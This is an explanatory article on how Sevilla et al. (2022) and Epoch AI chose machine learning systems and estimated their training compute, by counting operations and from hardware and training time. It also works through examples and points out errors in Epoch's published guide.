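# How Sevilla et al. (2022) built their dataset of machine learning training compute

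## Choosing which systems to include

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022, estimated how much arithmetic computers performed to train each one, and calculated how fast that amount had grown. The paper's six authors went on to co-found Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and has since extended the dataset to more than 3,700 models.

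Sevilla et al. counted training compute because progress in machine learning is hard to predict and they wanted something measurable that moves with it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had already made this case in OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. They argued that better algorithms, more data and more computation all drive the field forward, but only computation is easy to measure. They also argued that the computation used to train a single model matters more than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre, because it is most likely to track how capable the best models are. It remains a proxy, since a better algorithm can get more out of the same amount of computation.

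### What counts as training compute

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

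All of this takes additions and multiplications. One such operation on decimal-style numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed. Llama 2-70B, the running example in Epoch AI's *Records*, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Meta used Nvidia A100 chips, which have a top speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a single chip running at that speed would have needed some 80 years. Amodei and Hernandez used another unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is also a quantity despite the speed in its name, and equals a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

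Training compute varies so widely that researchers compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The trend lines in the 2022 paper start at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in the 1950s and end, for the largest systems, at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a range of more than 19 orders of magnitude.

Sevilla and colleagues counted only the compute used in each system's final training run. Developers usually train a system several times before that, for example to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of the paper, explains that those earlier runs were left out because researchers rarely report them. The figures therefore understate the compute used to develop each system, by a factor that nobody outside the developer can work out.

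It is not always obvious where the final run begins. In Google's Neural Architecture Search project, researchers trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. According to OpenAI's worked example, one of those networks took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the whole search about 1.9 × 10²¹. Sevilla and colleagues list NASv3, a system from this project, among those that could reasonably be considered large-scale, which makes sense only if they counted the search. Counting it is defensible because the search was the published result, but another team could apply the same rule and get an estimate four orders of magnitude lower.

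Epoch's current definition of training compute is wider. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the total also includes the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on. Fine-tuning compute has its own column as well, so adding the two columns risks counting it twice. The definition still excludes discarded experiments.

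### Earlier counts and the origin of the dataset

Amodei and Hernandez covered 15 systems. Later studies have used their two methods of estimating compute, which are counting a model's operations and multiplying the hardware's speed by the training time. In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added ten older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer ones in 2021.

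OpenAI chose systems differently from Sevilla's team. Amodei and Hernandez wanted results that were fairly well known, gave enough detail for an estimate, and "used a lot of compute for their time". This is a sensible way to chart the biggest projects, but it means choosing systems by the same quantity whose growth the chart is meant to show. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, qualifies under the 2022 rules on citations alone. It took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI put it in an appendix on results with modest compute.

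Sevilla's dataset began as a collection of parameter counts. *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, his early call for volunteers, described a rough collection of over 100 counts that he and Pablo Villalobos had put together. Parameter counts were easy to find, but he conceded that they were hardly the most important thing to know about a system. His first inclusion criteria were already close to the final ones: more than 1,000 citations, an improvement of over 10% on the previous best system, or historical relevance, which he marked as subjective. By June 2021 the collection had 139 systems. In Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which presented the collection, Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón offered $5 for each mistake found or system added, and listed training compute among the things they wanted to include next. They titled the enlarged dataset *Parameter,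 Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, dated it 2021 and listed nine contributors.

The compute paper came out in February 2022, and Epoch was founded that April, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2022*. The paper's six authors were affiliated with five universities (Aberdeen, St Andrews, MIT, Tübingen and the Complutense in Madrid) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, also published in 2022, lists all six in a founding team of seven and presents the paper and its data as their earlier work. The dataset moved to Epoch with them. The citation in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2023 and 2024, keeps the 2021 title but lists Epoch as the author.

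### The 2022 selection rules

To count as a milestone in Sevilla et al. (2022), a system needed a learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art, meaning the best performance achieved so far. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context.

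The state of the art appears in both sets of criteria. In their summary, Sevilla et al. describe the first requirement more loosely, as having the goal of pushing the state of the art. On that reading the two criteria are not redundant, because every paper had to aim at better performance, and a large enough improvement made it notable. The summary also adds that where two papers described the same system, Sevilla et al. kept the more influential one.

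Sevilla et al. chose systems from 2020 onward subjectively instead of applying the formal tests, because recent papers had not had time to collect citations. This exception is significant because about half of the dataset dates from December 2017 or later, and many of the largest language models appeared in the 2020s. Sevilla et al. do not describe how they made these choices, so a reader can check whether a given recent system belongs but cannot reproduce the list.

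Sevilla et al. found candidate systems in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most cited papers of leading conferences, and suggestions from individuals. They also used Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and benchmark results. With permission, they added entries from three projects then tracking large models: Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker.

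Sevilla and colleagues list several kinds of system that their search was more likely to miss. Closed commercial systems are under-represented because companies publish less about them. Some papers omit facts needed to estimate compute, such as total training time. The search also favoured work in English, although they doubt that this matters much because nearly all notable research appears in English. The first two gaps seem more serious. A system had to be both notable and documented well enough for somebody to estimate its compute, so a notable system could be left out because its company published too little. Sevilla and colleagues add that judging notability subjectively probably tilts the sample towards large and recent models, which could affect the growth rates they later fitted.

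### From 123 systems to 3,731

In autumn 2023, Epoch AI was preparing to add 1,000 systems to the collection, and by January 2024 it had replaced the original Google Sheet with a database. The 2022 paper had 98 compute estimates for systems from 2010 onward. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports 333 for notable models from 2010 to May 2024. When Epoch AI opened a public data hub in June 2024, the collection held over 800 notable models, many without a compute figure.

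Later totals are much larger, partly because Epoch AI changed which models it reported. According to its *Changelog*, it extended its documentation in July 2025 from notable models to every model on record. The wider set includes models that staff came across in other research, for instance on algorithmic progress or AI in biology. By this broader count, Epoch AI's explorer page, *Data on AI Models*, had over 3,000 models in September 2025, and the records page had 3,731 in late November 2026.

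Epoch AI flags 1,128 of those 3,731 models as notable and gives a training compute value for 1,429. All 123 models in the 2022 dataset had compute estimates, so comparing 123 with 3,731 would exaggerate the growth. The 1,429 models with compute values are a closer match, at nearly twelve times as many, but they include some not flagged as notable. A fair comparison would count only models that are notable and have a compute value. Readers can find that number by downloading the free database and filtering on both columns.

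Coverage is uneven across time and subject. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, in June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, compared with 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. Only 215 models of any kind came from before 2010. Epoch has never searched that early period systematically and relies on textbooks and reviews for it, so the old entries are mostly systems that later authors thought worth mentioning. For new releases, Epoch runs an automated web search each week, and staff add models they find themselves. Epoch usually adds prominent models within days or weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

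### The criteria now

Epoch now separates two questions that the 2022 authors treated as one: whether a model belongs in the database, and whether it is notable.

| | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required of every entry | Learning component, experimental results, advance on the state of the art | Reliable documentation, learning component, a model that somebody actually trained |
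| Role of the notability tests | A system must meet at least one to enter | A model must meet at least one to count as notable; others can stay in the database |
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| State of the art | An important advance | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark |
| History | Historical importance | Historical significance equivalent to the other tests |
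| Use | Deployment in a notable context | Over one million monthly active users |
| Training cost | No test | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Judgement | Subjective choice from 2020 onward | Staff may add models of any date that are as notable as the rest |

The current criteria replace several vague phrases with numbers. For example, a benchmark now counts as "recognised" if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Most of the changes loosen the criteria, but the higher citation threshold tightens them. A paper with 2,000 citations and no other distinction would have qualified in 2022 but would not count as notable today.

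In September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost test's 1% threshold is therefore several million dollars for new models, which makes its $1 million floor irrelevant to them. The cost and user tests help fill a gap in the 2022 criteria, because a commercial model with no research paper has no citations to count but can still qualify through its training cost or popularity. However, training cost depends heavily on training compute, so the cost test brings back some of OpenAI's 2018 approach, which selected systems partly for being large.

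Epoch illustrates the rules with worked cases. It includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951, because the machine learned, it was one of the first neural learning systems, and other sources confirm that it existed, though it has no paper of its own. Epoch excludes Minsky's later theoretical work on the same subject, despite its historical importance, because nobody trained a model for it.

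The other case is *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which studies how performance changes as models and games grow. Epoch excludes it because it has few citations, its models are small, and it does not attempt a state-of-the-art result. Those are all reasons why it is not notable, but under the two-part scheme in the table, a documented and trained model can have an entry without being notable. The exclusion therefore fits the older, narrower database better than the present one.

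Epoch AI's explorer page still listed the citation threshold as 1,000 in July 2026, a month after the documentation listed it as 5,000, and Epoch AI had not corrected the page by late November. It used the 1,000 threshold in its May 2024 analysis, so it raised the threshold at some point in the following two years, but the changelog had no entry for the change as of May 2026. The explorer page also has two definitions of a notable model, one with a cost test and one without.

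The definition of "frontier" also depends on the date. In May 2024 Epoch defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview of the documentation, gave the same definition in June 2026, as did the explorer page in July. By November both the explorer and the records page used the top five. Epoch seems to have changed the definition deliberately during 2026 and may not have updated the overview yet, so two charts of "frontier models" from the same year may show different sets. The downloadable data are a better guide to the citation threshold than any of the descriptions, because each notable model is labelled with the criteria it met. The lowest citation counts among the models labelled "highly cited" will show which threshold Epoch's staff have been applying.

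## Counting the operations in a training run

When a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, anyone can calculate the model's training compute with a few multiplications. OpenAI used this method for most of the systems in its 2018 analysis. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the same six people who wrote the 2022 paper, has the clearest instructions.

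### From one layer to a whole run

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. In a fully connected layer, every input neuron connects to every output neuron, and each connection has its own weight, which is one of the model's parameters. To get one output, the computer multiplies each of N inputs by a weight and adds the results, which takes N multiplications and about N additions. A layer with M outputs therefore takes about 2NM FLOP. Adding a constant to each output and applying a simple function takes only about 2M more, which is small enough to ignore. The forward pass through the whole network thus takes about 2 FLOP per connection.

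The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer needs two results from each layer. It works out how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. Forward and backward passes together therefore cost three times the forward pass:

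training compute = forward-pass FLOP × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Instead of the number of epochs, many papers give the number of training steps and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes in each step. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the total number of examples processed, which is the same as the dataset size times the number of epochs.

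The factor of 3 is an approximation. In a 2021 analysis that Epoch AI now hosts, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found that the ratio of backward to forward FLOP can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients back to, so its ratio is 1:1. Updating the weights also takes operations, which can raise the ratio to 3:1 when batches are very small. Hobbhahn reproduced both extremes with small test networks, but he had to correct for operations that his measuring software miscounted, so the algebra is better evidence than the measurements.

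Updating the weights adds very little compute when batches are large, because it happens only once per batch. Adam, a common update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter. Spread over a batch of 25,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with about 6 for the forward and backward passes.

For other kinds of layer, only the forward count changes:

| Layer | Weights | Forward FLOP |
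|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, N inputs to M outputs | NM | 2NM |
| Convolution over an H × W image with C channels, using D filters of K × K and stride S | K²CD | 2K²CHWD/S² |
| Simple recurrent layer, N inputs to M outputs | (N + M)M | 2(N + M)M per step |
| LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent layer | 4(N + M)M | 8(N + M)M per step |
| Word embedding, V words as vectors of length W | VW | 0 |

Some papers report the number of operations in a forward pass, which saves adding them up layer by layer, but they may count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. OpenAI's estimate for ResNet, an image-recognition network, started from a reported 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image. Doubling that to get FLOP, tripling it to include the backward pass, and multiplying by 1.2 million images and 128 epochs gives about 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

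### The shortcut for language models

In a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived this rule for the Transformer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For Llama 2-70B it gives 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch's figure of roughly 8 × 10²³. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, the token count has to include the repeats.

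The rule leaves out the arithmetic that a Transformer's attention layers do to compare each token with the others in the context, the stretch of text the model processes at once. These comparisons use no parameters, and the arithmetic per token grows with the length of the context. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of this extra arithmetic to the rule's count as the context length divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). With a width of 8,192, the extra arithmetic is about 6% of the rule's count at a context of 4,096 tokens and 100% at 65,536 tokens.

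### A worked example: the original Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a Transformer for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Epoch's guide uses the larger of the paper's two main versions, which had a width of 1,024, and assumes sentences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. The model had six pairs of encoder and decoder layers, and each pair contained three attention sublayers and two feed-forward sublayers (small fully connected networks).

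| Part | Calculation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| One attention sublayer | 2 × 16 × (64 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) | 2.6 × 10⁶ |
| One feed-forward sublayer | 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Six encoder-decoder pairs | 6 × (3 × 2.6 × 10⁶ + 2 × 1.7 × 10⁷) | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Output layer | 2 × 1,024 × 30,000 | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| Whole forward pass | 2.5 × 10⁸ + 6.1 × 10⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁸ |

Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Multiplying that by 3 and by 3.1 × 10⁸ gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

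Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Using 25,000 is still right, because source tokens go through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, so one of each makes one full pass through the model. Using 50,000 with the full parameter count would double the result. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, does the equivalent for the encoder-decoder model T5 by counting all the tokens but only half the parameters for each.

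As a check, the shortcut gives 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion, or 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40% more than the guide's answer. Most of the gap comes from the attention row. In the guide's calculation, each of the 16 parallel attention heads takes in 64 numbers per token, but in the design that Vaswani and colleagues describe, each head takes in the full vector of 1,024. Replacing the first 64 in that row with 1,024 raises the sublayer to 8.5 × 10⁶ FLOP, the forward pass to about 4.2 × 10⁸, and the total to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸.

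Epoch AI's documentation repeats the example and adds a parameter count, which should have exposed the mistake. But the documentation also mistakenly counts three separate vocabulary matrices where Vaswani and colleagues used a single shared one, and the extra parameters roughly make up for those missing from attention. The total of 210 million therefore seems to confirm the calculation. The effect on the compute estimate is modest, since OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

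### Where the shortcut fails

In convolutional networks, which mostly process images, the number of parameters doesn't determine the number of operations, because a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same weights at every position. The first layer of DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, had 3,072 filter weights, according to OpenAI's description. It applied them at 20 × 20 positions, which takes 1.23 million multiply-adds per input. Counting 2 FLOP per parameter would understate that layer's compute by a factor of 400. The rule of 2 FLOP per connection still holds, because each use of a weight is a separate connection.

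The shortcut overestimates compute if the parameter count includes a language model's input embeddings. The model converts each input token into a vector by looking it up in a table, which takes almost no arithmetic regardless of the table's size. The output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, requires a full matrix multiplication. The shortcut is therefore most accurate when the parameter count leaves out the input table and includes the output matrix. If the model uses the same matrix for both, as the 2017 Transformer did, that matrix is counted once.

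Whether to count the vocabulary matrices makes little difference for large models. In a 16-billion-parameter example from *How To Scale Your Model*, the two matrices hold less than 2% of the parameters. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), they hold between 15% and 67%. The counting method also affects later analysis. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three ways of counting FLOP per token on the same training runs, and the fitted exponent, which describes how quickly a model's error falls as compute grows, ranges from 0.065 to 0.074.

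Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch therefore counts only the active experts. If a model has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, applying the shortcut to all its parameters could overstate the compute up to fourfold. The overstatement is a little smaller in practice because every token uses the attention layers.

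Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. The forward cost in the table is for one step, so it must be multiplied by the sequence length. Any layer that runs once per sequence is added separately. OpenAI's estimate for Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system, counts 0.38 billion multiply-adds per word, 652 million words and 7.5 epochs. With the usual factors of 2 and 3, those inputs give 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but OpenAI printed 7.3 × 10¹⁸, so either one of the inputs or the result must be wrong.

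Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs extra forward passes to produce those attempts. For a dense language model, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. Training on every generated token therefore takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If only a tenth of the tokens are kept for training, the total rises to about 26 for each token kept, because ten tokens had to be generated. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that self-play, where a system learns by competing against itself, relies heavily on this kind of computation.

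It is not obvious how much supporting work belongs in a training run's total compute. Epoch AI's totals leave out work such as generating synthetic data, according to a 2025 article it wrote with staff at Google DeepMind. For the language model Phi-4, which the article describes as a relatively extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget.

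### How one wrong formula inflated an estimate 700 times

The second worked example in Epoch's guide is an invented network that processes sequences of 20 images, each 400 × 400 pixels with 5 channels. A convolutional layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 with a stride of 2, so the filters move two pixels at a time. An LSTM with 256 outputs follows, then a tiny fully connected layer. Training takes 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences per batch.

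The example puts the convolution at 2H²W²CD/S², or 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image. The guide's own table has a different formula, the one given above:

2K²CHWD/S² = 2 × 5² × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 / 2² = 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP

The corrected count for the convolution is 6,400 times lower. The LSTM, which the example left out as negligible, now takes more computation than the convolution, at 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. The two together take about 1.47 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. Multiplying by 20 images per sequence, 128,000 sequences, and a factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the whole run. The guide's answer of 7.9 × 10¹⁸ is about 700 times too high.

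A reader could catch this without knowing the right formula. The wrong formula does not contain K, so it gives the same FLOP count for a 5 × 5 filter as for a 50 × 50 one. A reader could also count the weights. The layer has 5 × 5 × 5 × 16 = 2,000 weights and applies them at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, which makes 80 million multiply-adds, or 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. A convolution avoids linking every input value to every output value, but the figure of 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP counts all those links, as if the layer were fully connected.

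The mistake seems to come from an earlier version of the guide. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, had the wrong formula in both its table and its example. Someone later corrected the table but not the example. Epoch's documentation still had the wrong formula in its own table on 30 May 2026. The network in the example is invented and is not in any dataset, but the formula could cause large errors elsewhere. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters and a 224 × 224 image, it overstates the compute by a factor of more than 5,000.

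The guide also has a much smaller inconsistency. Its appendix on recurrent networks multiplies the operations in the forward pass by 3.5, while the main text uses 3, even for the recurrent example above. Using 3.5 raises the result by 17%. The higher factor comes from assuming that a backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as a forward pass. The same ratio appears in the appendix on dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, and is probably left over from an earlier estimate.

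A reader can check an estimate independently by building the network in code, counting the operations in the forward pass automatically and multiplying by 3. Epoch AI found that many packages count the forward pass correctly, but the tool it chose for the backward pass sometimes overcounted and sometimes undercounted. It also helps to check whether a package counts a multiply-add as one operation or two.

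### Why Epoch prefers this method

Epoch counts operations whenever it knows enough about the architecture and the data. Counting avoids having to guess how much of the chips' top speed the developer achieved, which is usually necessary when estimating compute from the hardware and training time. It also works for older papers that describe a network in detail but do not mention the hardware.

The count covers only the arithmetic that training requires, which can be less than the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the standard formula omits the extra 2. Secrecy is a more serious limit, because the method can't be used without the amount of training data and either the parameter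 count or a design from which to derive it.

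## Estimating compute from hardware and training time

Some developers who say little about their training data still report which chips they used and for how long. That is enough for another kind of estimate:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak throughput × utilization rate

Peak throughput is the highest speed on the chip's datasheet, in FLOP/s, and the utilization rate is the share of that speed the training run achieved. If the time is in seconds, the product is in FLOP.

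### Chip-days, chips and number formats

Papers often combine the training time and the number of chips in one figure, such as GPU-days. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most developers train on.) For example, 128 chips running for two days use 256 chip-days. Some figures cover several models. Meta reported 3.3 million GPU-hours for the whole Llama 2 family, but according to Epoch AI's notes, the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 of them. Using the family total would nearly double the estimate for that model.

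When a paper didn't name the chip, Sevilla's team looked for clues, such as Google's habit of training on its own chips, called TPUs. Failing that, they used the average peak throughput of the chips in that year's papers, from a table in Epoch AI's 2022 guide that draws on 35 publications. The table's 16-bit average for 2019 is 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is higher than the 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of Nvidia's A100, released a year later. Some entries probably count a board with several chips as one unit. If so, multiplying the average by the number of individual chips would overestimate the compute.

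The number format can affect the estimate more than the chip. Chips multiply 16-bit numbers (FP16) much faster than 32-bit ones (FP32), and datasheets list a separate peak for each format. In the guide's table for 2018, the average is 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32 and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in FP16, nearly twelve times as high. For work from before 2019 that doesn't mention a format, the guide's default is FP32. For later work, the assumed format depends on who trained the model. Sevilla's team expected companies with large models to have engineers who would use the fastest format available, but the few PhD students they asked mostly hadn't tried to optimise anything.

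For people like these students, the format depends on the software's default settings. PyTorch, a widely used software library, added a feature for switching to FP16 automatically in mid-2020, but users have to turn it on. The guide incorrectly treats it as the default from that date, so FP32 remains a reasonable guess for small academic projects after mid-2020. Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify number formats, and it got 4% wrong on a test set of 192 models. The format affects only the assumed speed, because Epoch counts a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one FLOP each.

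The peak speeds on a datasheet can also mislead. The A100's datasheet lists a second set of peaks, twice as high, for networks in which half the weights are zero, but the guide treats these as irrelevant to training. The highest FP16 figures apply only when all the computation runs on the chip's tensor cores, which are special circuits for matrix multiplication. Tensor cores reach full speed only if the network meets certain conditions, such as having some dimensions that are multiples of 8. If the network probably doesn't meet them, an estimator can use the chip's FP16 speed without tensor cores or assume a lower utilization rate.

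### Why chips run below their peak

A chip can do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply numbers. The A100 reads about 2 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory, so it reaches its peak speed only when it performs about 150 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications can reach this ratio because they use each number many times, but simpler steps, such as adding a constant to every value, can't. When many chips share the work, they also spend time exchanging results over a network that is slower than their memory, and some chips wait for others to finish.

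In 2022, Sevilla's team recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. They expected less from language models because big models have to be spread over more chips. In an earlier version of the guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wrote that they were uncertain which rate was best, and the evidence they collected varied widely:

| Training run | Utilization | Basis |
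|---|---|---|
| Image networks on a single Nvidia P100 | 30–75% | Hobbhahn's measurements |
| Systems in OpenAI's 2018 analysis | 33% | Assumption |
| GPT-3 | 25% | A 2021 study of carbon emissions |
| GShard, a Google translation model | 39% | The same study |
| Language models trained by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft | 43–52% | Developers' report |
| LaMDA, a Google dialogue model | 56.5% | Developers' report |
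| A large project that tries to optimise | 25% | Subjective estimate |
| A project that doesn't try hard | 10% | Subjective estimate |

The range in the top row depends on an uncertain assumption about numerical precision. Hobbhahn counted each multiply-add as one operation, although Nvidia's peak figure counts it as two. His justification was that PyTorch had presumably converted everything to half precision, which would double the speed and cancel the difference. If the networks ran in FP32, the real rates were twice as high, from 60% to 150%, but a chip can't exceed 100% if the operations are counted correctly.

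He also found utilization rates of around 4% for two networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet. The chips were probably mostly idle. He blamed the profiler, the tool that counted operations during training, but the rates were also low when he multiplied a different tool's count of the forward pass by 3. Both networks save arithmetic by using a type of convolution that performs few operations on each number it reads, so memory speed limits how fast they train. For networks like these, the 40% default could overstate compute about tenfold.

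Epoch's current documentation gives 30–50% as the typical hardware utilization rate for large distributed runs. When a developer doesn't report this rate, Epoch bases its guess on comparable models from around the same time.

### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Developers use two definitions of utilization. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the training calculation requires. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including any part of the forward pass that they repeat to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass makes HFU a third higher than MFU.

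Deepak Narayanan and colleagues included the repeated work in the 43–52% rates shown in the table. In the appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), they multiply the operations in each layer's forward pass by four, where the standard formula multiplies by three. Removing the repeated pass lowers their range to about 32–39%, much closer to the 2022 defaults. Using an HFU in the hardware formula gives the number of operations the chips performed, which is higher than an estimate from counting the model's operations.

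Epoch prefers MFU where it is available, but its database has an MFU for only 63 of 3,731 models and an HFU for 25. Some of these values aren't independent evidence. The MFU for Llama 2-70B is 0.4191975, which is exactly 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed in the reported GPU-hours. Someone seems to have calculated the utilization from the compute estimate, so using it to check that estimate would be circular.

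### Image GPT and Llama 2-70B

Image GPT was a 2020 OpenAI model that generated pictures one pixel at a time. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, but did not mention the number format. Epoch assumes FP16, because a large company trained the model in 2020. Nvidia's datasheet gives the V100 a tensor-core peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Since that peak is hard to reach, Epoch uses 30% utilization, the lower of its two defaults:

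2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Assuming 40% utilization instead of 30% would raise the estimate by a third. Assuming FP32 would change it far more, cutting it to about 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, because the V100's peak in that format is only 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

For Llama 2-70B, Epoch's notes use the 1,720,320 GPU-hours, the A100's BF16 peak and an assumed 40% utilization:

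1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more. The two estimates would match if Meta had achieved 43.5% utilization, which is well within the normal range.

### How well the methods agree

Sevilla's team applied both methods to "a few models" (the guide doesn't give a number), and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Utilization alone could explain a gap that size, since a 50% rate gives 1.67 times as much compute as a 30% rate. Based on these comparisons, the team wrote that most of the paper's estimates should be accurate within a factor of about two. However, they could only compare the methods on models with enough published detail for both, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy for models whose chip or number format the team had to guess.

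The original Transformer makes a good test because its developers published their own figure. Vaswani and colleagues reported 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the larger version, which they trained for 3.5 days on eight P100 chips. They multiplied the time by the number of chips and by 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which they described as an estimate of each chip's sustained speed:

3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

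But 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s is about the P100's peak, which Nvidia lists as 9.3 or 10.6 × 10¹² in FP32, depending on the version. The published total is therefore what the chips could have done at full speed. At 30% utilization, it falls to 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the 7 × 10¹⁸ that Epoch gets by counting operations. The match is partly luck, because Epoch's count leaves out some of the attention arithmetic. The corrected count of 9.3 × 10¹⁸ implies 40% utilization, which is still plausible and happens to equal the 2022 default for networks other than large language models.

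When a paper reports its training compute, Epoch normally enters that number directly. But the reported number can itself be an estimate that assumes the hardware ran at full speed, in which case copying it would overstate the compute by a factor of about 2.5.

Epoch AI also found that, across many models, the product of chip speed, number of chips and training time grew 4.3-fold a year, while recorded training compute grew 4.2-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. This agreement supports the compute estimates less than it seems to, because some of them come from the same hardware data, and the growth rates would still agree if Epoch had assumed too low a utilization rate for every model.

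### When developers publish neither set of facts

When less information is available, Epoch fills the gaps with assumptions and second-hand reports. For GPT-4, it used such reports to estimate how long training took and what hardware was used.

Epoch can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it takes the scores of models whose training compute it knows and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating score to compute. It then uses these curves to find how much compute corresponds to the scores of the model it is estimating. To check the method, Epoch leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It can also combine the results with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer owned.

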